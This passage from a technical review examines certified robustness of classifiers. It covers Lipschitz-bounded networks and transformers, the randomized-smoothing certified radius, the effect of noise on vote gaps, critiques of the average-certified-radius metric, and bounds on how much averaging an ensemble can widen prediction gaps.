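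Adding an offset allows a network to be both calibrated and robust. With ξ = 3, LiST reached 63.1% certified accuracy and 53.0% accuracy under attack, both slightly better than the fixed network with L = 4. Its clean accuracy was about a point lower, at 76.9%, but its calibration error was 1.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the fixed network. With the offset, the loss keeps training the network to widen each image's lead until that lead is well above zero. Changing L alone cannot do this without also changing how quickly the loss levels off.

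### Smooth networks at equal accuracy, and transformers

In the experiments with different values of L, clean accuracy changed along with smoothness. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) reports a smaller test with accuracy held fixed, comparing two simple fully connected networks that both had an accuracy of about 45% on the CIFAR-10 test set. The upper bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants were 15.2 and 7,618.8. These bounds use a norm that averages over the numbers in a vector, so only their ratio, about 500, is comparable with the results above.

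On 2,000 unmodified test images, the smoother network gave the correct class a lower average probability than the other network did. But as the attacks grew stronger, this probability fell slowly for the smoother network and sharply for the other. The smoother network also kept more of its accuracy under larger perturbations. These results come close to directly demonstrating the claim by Petrov and colleagues, although the probability of the correct class is not quite the prediction gap. The two networks also used different training algorithms, so smoothness may not be the only cause.

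Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder to train under a Lipschitz limit. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by weights that also depend on the input. Brau and colleagues explain that this product lets the output change arbitrarily fast as the input grows, so standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues therefore rescaled the attention calculation, took a weighted average of each layer's input and output instead of adding them, removed the usual normalisation steps and limited the size of every weight matrix.

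In a comparison of language models with 145 million parameters, a standard model correctly predicted the next piece of internet text 39.4% of the time, while a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 did so 21.2% of the time. Based on the reported losses, the geometric mean probability of the correct answer was 3.8% for the standard model and 0.6% for the smooth one. The smooth model was therefore both less accurate and less confident in the right answers, and we cannot separate the two effects using these results.

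Loosening the limits on the weights let a model match the standard model's accuracy, but raised its Lipschitz bound to 10^264. Dividing any realistic prediction gap by that bound gives a certificate too small to be useful. The model's true Lipschitz constant is probably much smaller. On one large batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, so it operated far from the worst case that the bound assumes. Keeping the bound small does not always reduce accuracy this much. On Shakespeare's text, a model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy.

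*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, presented in 2026, proves that a class of transformers with a built-in Lipschitz limit can approximate any function in a Lipschitz-constrained family. The proof does not establish how large these models' gaps become after training. *LipShiFT*, a 2025 paper on image classification, reports that training a Lipschitz-limited transformer for large margins strongly restricts its weights. As of late 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

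## How Gaussian noise makes a classifier smoother and its vote closer

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier smooth without limiting the network, so it works with any architecture, including transformers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, has the network classify each copy, and predicts the class with the most votes. A small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote shares change slowly even where the network's own output jumps. The smoothness of the resulting classifier depends on σ, the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number.

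More noise makes the vote shares smoother, but it also pushes more of the noisy copies across the decision boundary, which usually makes the vote closer. Petrov and colleagues' only measurements for the claim come from classifiers of this kind.

### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of x to the most common class, and let p_B be the probability for the runner-up. The prediction gap is then the vote gap, p_A − p_B. Lecuyer and colleagues gave the first robustness guarantee for such a vote, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved that the prediction cannot change within the radius

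R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.16) ≈ −1. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.84 and 0.16, the radius is therefore about 0.5.

The proof looks for the network whose vote would suffer most from a perturbation δ:

1. Many different networks could give the top class a share of p_A at x. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the share falls fastest if the class occupies everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
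2. That boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving x towards it by ‖δ‖ reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
3. By the same argument, a rival's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
4. The top class stays ahead as long as the share in step 2 exceeds the share in step 3, which is true whenever ‖δ‖ is less than R.

R is the largest radius we can certify from the two shares alone, because some network with the same shares would change its prediction just beyond R. A particular network may be robust beyond R. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and changed its prediction in 17% of cases with perturbations of up to 1.5R, and in 53% with perturbations of up to 2R.

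### Estimating the vote from samples

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. They classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, they calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, they certify a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise they abstain.

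Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Brau and colleagues name this computing time and the merely probabilistic guarantee as the two main drawbacks of smoothing compared with Lipschitz-limited networks, which need only one pass through the network. Sampling 100,000 copies also limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, because the lower bound on p_A stays slightly below 1 even if every copy receives the same label.

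Step 4 treats all the remaining votes as going to a single rival, which understates the gap when several classes share those votes. Suppose σ = 1, the top class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 15%. The formula with both shares gives a radius of 0.46, but the procedure abstains because the top class has less than half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that using both shares matters more at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out. Delattre and colleagues compared the two versions on ImageNet images. The radii matched at σ = 0.25, but at σ = 0.5 the one-share radius was less than half the two-share radius, and at σ = 0.6 it was zero.

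### How fast the vote gap can change

The gap constant M of a smoothed classifier has an upper bound. For a noisy copy x + ε, let u be 1 if the network chooses class A, −1 if it chooses class B, and 0 otherwise. The difference between the two vote shares at x is the average of u over the noise.

1. For Gaussian noise, the slope of this average in a direction v of length 1 is the average of u·(v·ε)/σ².
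2. Since u is never larger than 1 or smaller than −1, the slope is at most the average of |v·ε|/σ².
3. The number v·ε is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so its average absolute value is σ·√(2/π).
4. Therefore M is at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ.

Doubling the noise level halves this bound for any network. Dividing the vote gap by the bound gives a certified radius of about 1.25·σ·(p_A − p_B), which we call the simple radius. It never exceeds the radius of Cohen and colleagues, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ is greater than √(2π) everywhere except at 1/2, where they are equal. The two radii are almost equal when both shares are near 1/2. As the vote approaches unanimity, the simple radius levels off at about 1.25σ, while the radius of Cohen and colleagues keeps growing.

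Petrov and colleagues use a looser constant, allowing each vote share a slope of up to √(2/π)/σ. Adding the slopes of the two classes gives 1.60/σ, which halves every simple radius. Delattre and colleagues prove that each share's slope is at most half of √(2/π)/σ, which agrees with the bound derived above. The factor of two doesn't affect comparisons between noise levels, because it shrinks all the radii by the same proportion.

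### A flat boundary

Suppose two classes meet at a flat boundary and an input lies 0.5 away from it. The top class then has a vote share of Φ(0.5/σ).

| σ | Noisy copies across the boundary | Vote gap | Bound on M | Simple radius | Radius from Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.95 | 3.19 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.68 | 1.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

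The gap falls as σ rises, as the claim predicts, but the classifier's robustness does not change. Smoothing leaves a flat boundary where it was, because the noise is symmetric and most noisy copies of an input stay on its side. Cohen and colleagues prove that their radius equals the true distance to such a boundary at every noise level. The simple radius even grows, because M falls faster than the gap.

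The vote gap is a poor measure of the distance to the boundary here because the vote shares crowd together near 0 and 1. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the top share gives 0.5/σ, which is the distance in units of the noise level, and multiplying by σ gives the distance itself, 0.5.

### A narrow class region

Noise does reduce robustness when a class occupies a narrow region. Suppose one class fills a slab 1 unit thick, another class fills the space on both sides, and the input lies at the centre of the slab. The distance to the boundary is again 0.5, but noisy copies of the input can now leave the slab in two directions. The last column of the table gives the actual distance at which the smoothed classifier's prediction changes.

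| σ | Vote share of the slab's class | Vote gap | Radius from Cohen and colleagues | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

At σ ≈ 0.74, half of the noisy copies fall outside the slab and the certified radius reaches zero. Above that level, the outer class wins the vote everywhere, even at the slab's centre. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius has already fallen by about half, while the smoothed boundary has hardly moved. The guarantee must hold for the worst arrangement of classes that fits the vote, so it cannot take into account that the stray copies left the slab on both sides.

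The prediction gap then grows again. At the centre, the outer class leads by 0.23 when σ = 1 and by 0.61 when σ = 2. If the slab's class is correct, the signed margin falls steadily, from 0.91 at σ = 0.25 to −0.61 at σ = 2. So in this example, once the smoothed classifier no longer predicts the slab's class anywhere, further smoothing increases the prediction gap, though it still lowers the signed margin.

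Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, analysed this effect for several shapes. A ball-shaped region disappears at a smaller σ as the number of dimensions grows. With two classes, a ball of radius 1 disappears at σ = 0.65 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.14 in 50. The noise has a typical length of σ·√d in d dimensions, so when d is large, most noisy copies leave the ball even if each input number changes only a little. Cone-shaped regions never disappear, but their tips retreat by a distance proportional to σ.

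Images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 all fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues show that a class region contained in this ball has no certifiable points once σ reaches about 0.71, whatever the resolution. Some networks have useful certificates at σ = 1, so their class regions must extend well beyond the range of valid images. Training on noisy images can produce such regions, because the noise pushes many pixel values below 0 or above 1.

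The researchers also smoothed a CIFAR-10 network that had not been trained on noisy images. Without smoothing, its accuracy ranged from 78% on the hardest class to 96% on the easiest. With smoothing at σ = 0.5, it classified 98% of one class correctly but got every image wrong in more than three quarters of the classes. Networks trained and smoothed at σ = 0.5 had accuracies between 42% and 82% across the classes. At σ = 1, the range was 21% to 73%. Training on noise therefore prevents most of the damage, but some classes still lose much more accuracy than others.

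### The gaps that Petrov and colleagues measured

The last column of the table shows the average gaps that Petrov and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-10 networks, divided by the tighter bound on M.

| σ | Average vote gap | Bound on M | Implied average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

The simple radius is proportional to the gap, so we can convert average gaps directly into average radii. The average radius from Cohen and colleagues' formula must be at least as large, but calculating it would require the votes for each image.

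The radius could have risen even if the smoother networks were no more robust. If half of the images were 0.18 from a flat boundary and the other half were 1.2 from one, smoothing would leave the boundaries in place, but the average gap would be 0.76, 0.63 and 0.46 at the three noise levels, almost exactly as measured. The implied average radius would rise from 0.24 to 0.57 only because the certificate covered more of the true distance, which would still average 0.69.

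The decision boundaries of real classifiers do move, because the training noise changed along with σ. To separate that effect from the effect of averaging, an experiment would need to smooth one fixed network at several noise levels, as Mohapatra and colleagues did, and record its gaps and signed margins as well as its accuracy.

The averages also include wrong predictions, which matters more at high noise levels, where more of the predictions are wrong.

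A fourth measurement shows that the noise level alone does not determine the gap. A ResNet50 trained and smoothed on ImageNet at σ = 1 had an average gap of 0.57 over 500 images, compared with 0.46 for the CIFAR-10 network at the same σ. Both classifiers have the same bound on M, and ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, which one might expect to split the vote further.

Image size could explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognisable under more noise. If we enlarge two images fourfold in each direction by repeating their pixels, the distance between them also grows fourfold. Averaging each block of 16 pixels would reduce the noise to a quarter. In the geometric limit 2g ≤ M·s, the enlarged images have the same M but a larger distance s, so they allow larger gaps.

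### What happens to accuracy

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, report certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 networks that were also trained with Gaussian noise. The table gives ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at four radii as percentages. The average radius counts a wrong prediction as zero, so the last column gives the average over correct predictions, which is the average radius divided by the accuracy.

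| σ | Accuracy | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Average radius | Average when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 15.9 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 29.4 | 18.2 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

From σ = 0.25 to σ = 1, the average radius of correct predictions grows by about 70%, but accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. Their product, the average radius with errors counted as zero, changes little and is highest at σ = 0.5. The least smooth network is best for certifying small perturbations. The smoothest network is best only at large radii, which the least smooth network cannot certify because its radius cannot exceed 3.8 × 0.25 ≈ 0.95.

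Mohapatra and colleagues found the same pattern over a wider range of noise levels. With errors counted as zero, the average certified radius rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.5, then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3. Among correct predictions, it rose throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80. The ratio of the two averages at σ = 3 implies that only about 18% of predictions were correct at that noise level.

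### Is the average certified radius a sound measure?

Many papers on randomized smoothing rank methods by their average certified radius, counting misclassified inputs as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop doing this. A classifier that always predicts the same class has a unanimous vote everywhere, so its average radius grows without limit as the number of noisy samples increases, even though it gets every other class wrong.

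A classifier that always predicts the same class can have a larger average certified radius in practice than a much better one. Suppose two classes are equally common and σ = 1. With 100,000 samples per image, the constant classifier has a radius of 3.8 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1.9. A classifier that gives the correct class 90% of the vote on every image has an average of at most 1.28. The ranking also depends on the number of samples. With 100 samples per image, the second classifier is slightly ahead, by 0.756 to 0.750, but with 50 or 200 it is slightly behind.

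The measure also favours images that are already easy. At σ = 1, raising the top share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.76. In a two-class problem, these changes increase the vote gap from 0.98 to 0.998 and from 0 to 0.52, respectively. The simple radius does not have this bias because it is proportional to the gap, but it gives weaker guarantees.

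Sun and colleagues found that newer training methods had raised the average certified radius partly by sacrificing accuracy on hard images. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS, a leading method, raised the average from 0.56 to 0.76, while accuracy fell from 68.7% to 62.3%. The researchers then matched that average with a method that discards hard images during training, and its accuracy was 59.3%. But both methods did improve certified accuracy at larger radii. At a radius of 1, CAT-RS raised it from 23.7% to 38.5%.

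These results also bear on the claim by Petrov and colleagues. All the networks at σ = 0.5 have the same bound on M, so the larger radii must come from more lopsided votes. Training can therefore widen the gap on some images at a fixed level of smoothness, as it did for Lipschitz-limited networks. With CAT-RS, the average radius keeps rising with the noise level, from 0.56 at σ = 0.25 to 0.76 at σ = 0.5 and 0.82 at σ = 1, so the peak at σ = 0.5 is not a general property of smoothing.

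Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of the correct class's vote share. When the number of samples is fixed, they also suggest choosing the best noise level separately for each radius. Either method would show whether a higher average came from many images or from a few very easy ones.

### When a smoother network increases the certified gap

Making the voting network itself smoother can widen the gap. Delattre and colleagues explain this through sampling uncertainty. A different set of noisy copies would give a slightly different result, so a certificate cannot use the measured gap directly. It must subtract an allowance from the top score and add one to the runner-up's.

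If the network gives each noisy copy a score between 0 and 1, such as a probability, the allowance can depend on how much that score varies between copies. With n copies, a sample variance S and an error probability α, it is

√(2·S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The Gaussian Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of a score under the noise by σ²L², where L is the score's Lipschitz constant. A smoother network's scores therefore vary less, so it needs a smaller allowance.

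Suppose there are 1,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. If each copy counts as one whole vote and a class gets about half the votes, the variance is 0.25 and the allowance is 0.079. If the network outputs probabilities instead, with L = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, the variance is at most about 0.01 and the allowance is 0.030. Subtracting the allowance for both classes reduces a measured gap of 0.30 to 0.14 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

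However, the measured gap is usually larger with whole votes than with softmax probabilities. Delattre and colleagues therefore try several ways of converting logits into scores on a small sample for each image, choose the one with the largest certified radius, and use it to certify the prediction on new samples. One option, sparsemax, sets the scores of unlikely classes to exactly zero and gives gaps larger than softmax does but smaller than whole votes do.

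They tested the method on an existing smoothed classifier that removes noise from each copy before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, with the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.2% at a radius of 0.5 and from 29.9% to 32.4% at a radius of 1. The improvement comes from a smaller sampling allowance, not a larger exact gap, so it is consistent with the claim that smoothness reduces gaps. It should shrink as the number of copies grows. With 100,000 copies, the two allowances in the example above would be 0.006 and 0.001.

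A smooth network has another benefit that does not depend on sampling. If a score has Lipschitz constant L, averaging it under noise reduces that constant. For scores between 0 and 1, the new constant is at most L·erf(1/(2√2·L·σ)), where erf, the error function, rises from 0 to 1. With L = 1.6 and σ = 0.25, the network's own Lipschitz constant and the usual smoothing bound are both 1.6, but the combined bound is about 1.26. A given gap therefore certifies a radius 26% larger than with either bound alone.

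To test this, Delattre and colleagues certified one CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 5 in three ways, using the certificate that divides the gap by √2·L. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 27.2% with the network's own Lipschitz constant and no smoothing, 28.2% with the usual smoothing bound, and 39.1% with the combined bound. The two smoothed versions average the same scores, so their gaps are the same, and the improvement from 28.2% to 39.1% comes from proving that the classifier is smoother than the usual bound guarantees.

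## Why averaging smooth classifiers adds little to the gap

An ensemble that averages its members' scores is often more accurate than any one of them. Petrov and colleagues asked whether it also has larger certificates. They concluded that averaging adds little when the members are robust, and that it can remove a guarantee that every member has.

### How the gap of an average forms

Suppose each member of an ensemble gives every class a score, which is either a probability or a vote share. The ensemble's score for a class is the weighted average of its members' scores for that class, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The table shows the scores for classes A, B and C in four ensembles, each with two equally weighted members.

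| Members' predictions | First member | Second member | Average | Members' gaps | Ensemble's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same top two classes | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Same top class only | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Different top classes | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 |
| Different top classes, same runner-up | 0.52, 0.48, 0 | 0, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.26, 0.48, 0.26 | 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.22 |

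If the members agree on the top two classes, the ensemble's gap is exactly the weighted average of their gaps, so it cannot exceed the largest of those gaps. If they agree only on the top class, averaging spreads the runner-up scores over several classes. The ensemble's gap is then at least the weighted average and can be larger than every member's gap, as in the second row.

Members with different top classes can cancel each other out, and Petrov and colleagues prove that some choice of weights always gives a gap of zero. As weight moves from one member to the other, the ensemble's prediction has to change somewhere, and two classes tie at that point. If one member scores cat 0.3 above dog and the other scores dog 0.1 above cat, the two classes tie when the first member has 25% of the weight. Disagreement can also widen the gap. In the last row, the ensemble predicts B with a clear lead,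 although neither member does.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that an ensemble's averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average. With two classes, the gap equals 2 × confidence − 1, so averaging cannot raise it above the members' average gap. With more classes, a lower score for the runner-up can offset the lost confidence.

Unlike its gap, an ensemble's signed margin is at least the weighted average of its members' signed margins at every input, because no rival class's average score can exceed the average of the members' highest rival scores. If A is the correct class in the third row, the members' signed margins are 0.6 and −0.6, which average to zero, and the ensemble's is also zero. The gap fell from 0.6 to zero only because the confidently wrong member also has a positive gap. A lower average gap therefore does not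 prove that an ensemble is less robust on the inputs it classifies correctly.

### Comparing certificates with S-Lipschitzness

The gap constant measures how steep a score difference can be, but not in which direction. Petrov and colleagues capture both steepness and direction by using the set S of all gradients a function can have. They call a function S-Lipschitz if any perturbation δ raises its value by at most the largest dot product c·δ over all c in S. If S is the set of all vectors of length L or less, this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

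The S-certificate uses the gradients of each rival class's score minus the top class's score. A perturbation is safe if, for every rival, the largest possible rise in this difference is smaller than the top class's lead. Suppose the input is a single number x and the two classes' scores are x − 1 and 1 − x. At x = −1, the second class leads by 4 and the difference has slope 2, so the ordinary certificate covers inputs from −3 to 1. The S-certificate covers every input below 1, because decreasing x only increases the lead.

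Averaging two classifiers also averages their gradients. The ensemble's gradient set contains every weighted sum of one gradient from each classifier. The ensemble's gap constant is at most the weighted average of the two classifiers' gap constants.

The ensemble may certify every perturbation that any member certifies, and more. It may also do worse than every member, certifying only some of the perturbations that all members certify. Otherwise, its certificate is in between. If all members have the same set S for every class, the outcome depends only on whether the ensemble's gap is above the largest member's gap, below the smallest, or between the two. Petrov and colleagues apply this to classifiers that use the same smoothing noise.

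They prove that when all members have the same top two classes, the ensemble's result always lies between those of its members, provided that each member uses one gradient set for all of its classes. When members have the same top class, the ensemble is never worse than all of them, even if they differ in smoothness. But requiring the same top class everywhere rules out any gain in accuracy, because the ensemble then makes the same predictions as each member.

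The average's certificate can have a larger radius than either member's, even if it lies between theirs as a set. Suppose the input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), one member's score difference is x₁, and the other's is x₂. At the point (1, 1), both members have a gap of 1 and a boundary at distance 1. Their average, (x₁ + x₂)/2, also has a gap of 1, but its boundary is √2 ≈ 1.41 away. The members' gradients point in different directions, so the average is less steep than either member.

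Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, prove a general form of this result. They consider two members that are both right and both robust within a distance R, and whose scores have little curvature. If the members are equally weighted and have equal leads, and the scores are exactly linear, the average is robust within

R / √(1 − (1 − cos θ)/2),

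where θ is the angle between the gradients of the two members' score differences. The gain is 41% at 90 degrees, 15% at 60 degrees and zero if the gradients are parallel.

This does not contradict the results of Petrov and colleagues, which compare what one can prove from the members' gradient sets. The usual bound for a smoothed classifier allows the steepest slope in every direction, so it gives the same value for the average as for each member and doesn't account for any cancellation. A method that computes slopes around each image can account for it. Zhang and colleagues chose weights for 12 robust handwritten-digit networks partly so that irrelevant slopes would cancel. At an l∞ perturbation of 0.3, they could not certify 34% of images, compared with 36% for a plain average.

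### The largest gap an average can reach

Suppose the largest gap among the members is r, there are K classes, and each member's scores add up to 1.

1. A member's top two scores add up to at most 1 and differ by at most r, so its top score is at most (1 + r)/2.
2. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the ensemble's top score is also at most (1 + r)/2.
3. The other K − 1 classes share at least (1 − r)/2, so the ensemble's runner-up has at least (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

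Subtracting gives the bound that Petrov and colleagues prove for any number of members and any weights:

ensemble's gap ≤ r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

With two classes, the last two terms cancel and the ensemble's gap cannot exceed r. With ten classes, the gap can rise by at most four ninths of the distance between r and 1. So if the best gap is 0.5, the ensemble's gap can be at most 0.72, and if the best gap is 0.9, it can be at most 0.94.

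Nine members can reach the bound for ten classes if they all have the same top class and each gives its remaining score to a different runner-up. For r = 0.5, each member gives 0.75 to the top class and 0.25 to its runner-up. The average gives 0.75 to the top class and 0.028 to each of the other nine classes.

How much this adds to the certified radius depends on the certificate. Averaging the members' vote shares gives the vote shares of a classifier that picks one member at random for each noisy copy, so the formula of Cohen and colleagues applies to the average too. The table shows the largest increases for nine members in this arrangement and ten classes, ignoring sampling error.

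| Members' gap | Ensemble's gap | Increase in simple radius | Increase in radius from both vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 178% | 286% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 44% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 5% | 27% |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% | 16% |

Gains shrink in both columns as the members become more robust, but much more slowly in the last column. The finding that averaging robust members gains almost nothing therefore depends partly on measuring robustness by the gap. The standard procedure for randomized smoothing uses only the top share, which is the same for the ensemble as for its members, so it would show no gain. With that procedure, averaging vote shares can never give a larger radius than the best member's.

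The bound also requires scores that add up to 1. For example, two members with logits (0, −0.1, −100) and (0, −100, −0.1) each have a gap of 0.1, but their average has a gap of about 50. Certificates for Lipschitz-limited networks usually use logits, so the bound does not apply to averages of these networks. *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) combines 1-Lipschitz networks and reports a gain for small ones.

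Few ensembles come close to the bound. Petrov and colleagues generated 1,000 ensembles of two to four members by drawing each member's probabilities for four classes at random. With equal weights, only a handful had a larger gap than their best member, and 43.2% had a smaller gap than their worst. Random members disagree far more often than trained networks do, so these results show what is mathematically possible rather than what to expect in practice.

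### Members of unequal smoothness

When one member is smoother than another, the ensemble's gap alone no longer determines its certified radius, because averaging also changes the gap constant. Petrov and colleagues give an example with two members that agree on the top two classes. The first has a gap of 1 and a gap constant of 1, so its certified radius is 1. The second has a gap of 0.75 and a gap constant of 0.4, so its radius is 1.88. Their equal average has a gap of 0.875 and a gap constant of 0.7, so its radius is 1.25.

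The ensemble's gap is larger than the smoother member's, but its radius is a third smaller. The ensemble's radius is an average of the members' radii, each weighted by the member's ensemble weight times its gap constant. The less smooth member therefore counts for 71% of the average, even though the ensemble weights are equal. A designer would do better here to use the smoother member alone.

An ensemble can certify a larger radius than either of its members if each member is strong against the class where the other is weak. Suppose one member gives three classes the scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0, with a gap constant of 1. Its radius is 0.2 against the second class and 0.6 against the third. Another member gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, with a gap constant of 0.5, so its radii are 0.8 and 0.2. Each member can therefore certify a radius of 0.2. In the average, the first class leads the second by 0.3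 and the third by 0.35, and the gap constant is at most 0.75, so the ensemble can certify a radius of 0.4.

Petrov and colleagues bound this kind of gain for two members with the same top class. Let m be the larger of the two members' smallest pair constants, and let Δ be the most by which any pair constant exceeds the smallest one in the same member. If q is the smaller of the two gaps, the ensemble's radius exceeds the better member's by at most

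1/m − q/(m + Δ).

The paper states this bound with the smaller of the two constants, but its proof ends with the larger one, which makes the bound tighter. In the example above, m = 1, Δ = 0 and q = 0.1, so the bound allows a gain of 0.9, although the actual gain is 0.2. If both members had a gap of 0.9 and all pair constants were 1, the gain could be at most 0.1.

A large Δ weakens the bound because each member may then be very robust against some classes and fragile against others. Petrov and colleagues expect robust classifiers to have large gaps and similar constants, and therefore to gain little from averaging. They also derive a sufficient condition for the average to beat both members. The condition is met when the members have different runners-up and each gives the other's runner-up a low enough score and all remaining classes very low scores. They think this is unlikely unless training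 encourages it.

### Does the tension between smoothness and gaps reduce the gains further?

Petrov and colleagues infer that gains from ensembles are probably even smaller than these bounds, because smoother members tend to have smaller gaps. But their bound on the gap seems to suggest the opposite, since smaller gaps among the members should leave more room for averaging to increase the gap. With ten classes, it allows a gain of 0.04 if the best member's gap is 0.9, but 0.24 if it is 0.46.

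The geometric limit removes much of that room. The argument does not appear in their paper, but it follows from the limit for a single classifier:

1. If every member has gap constant M, a perturbation δ changes each member's score difference between two given classes by at most M·‖δ‖.
2. The ensemble's score difference is a weighted average of these differences, so it also changes by at most M·‖δ‖.
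3. So the limit 2g ≤ M·s also holds for the ensemble.

Averaging smooth members therefore cannot raise the ensemble's gap above the limit for one classifier of the same smoothness. The next table applies both limits to ten classes and two inputs a distance of 1 apart. In each row, the members' gap at both inputs is three quarters of the geometric limit, so their certified radius is 0.375.

| Gap constant (M) | Members' gap | Limit from the members' gaps | Geometric limit | Largest ensemble radius |
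|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

At M = 0.2, the members' gaps alone would allow the ensemble a gap of 0.49, but the distance between the inputs limits it to 0.10. The inference is right about gaps because averaging can increase the gap by at most 0.025 at M = 0.2, compared with 0.18 at M = 1.6.

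It does not hold for certified radii. Dividing a small increase in the gap by a small constant gives the same increase in radius, 0.125, in each of the last three rows. The least smooth ensemble has the least room to improve, because the ceiling of 1 on probabilities restricts it most.

Even with averaging, the certified radius can't exceed half the distance between inputs from different classes. A single classifier based on the distances to each class can already reach this limit, so averaging can only help when training has left the individual classifiers short of it.

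Prach and Lampert's certified radii imply that almost all CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are at least 2 apart, so the geometric limit at a noise level of 1 is about 0.80 or more. The average gap measured for trained networks was only 0.46, so distance between the classes cannot be the main reason averaging failed to raise it.

### Measured gaps of ensembles

Petrov and colleagues tested averaging on networks released with *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth et al., 2021). They used six ResNet20 networks at each of three noise levels for CIFAR-10, and three ResNet50 networks at a noise level of 1 for ImageNet. The networks in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. They smoothed each network separately, then averaged the vote shares with equal weights. They evaluated 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 500 ImageNet images.

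The table compares the ensemble's average gap with one member's average gap, and with the averages of the largest and smallest member gaps at each image. The last two columns give the share of images where the ensemble's gap was larger than every member's, and the share where it was smaller than every member's.

| Dataset | σ | Smallest member gap | One member | Ensemble | Largest member gap | Above every member | Below every member |
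|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.4% | 10.2% |

The ensemble had a larger gap than its best member on only seven ImageNet images and no CIFAR-10 images. All seven gains were far below the theoretical maximum. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are more ways for the members' runners-up to differ, which may be why the gains occurred only there.

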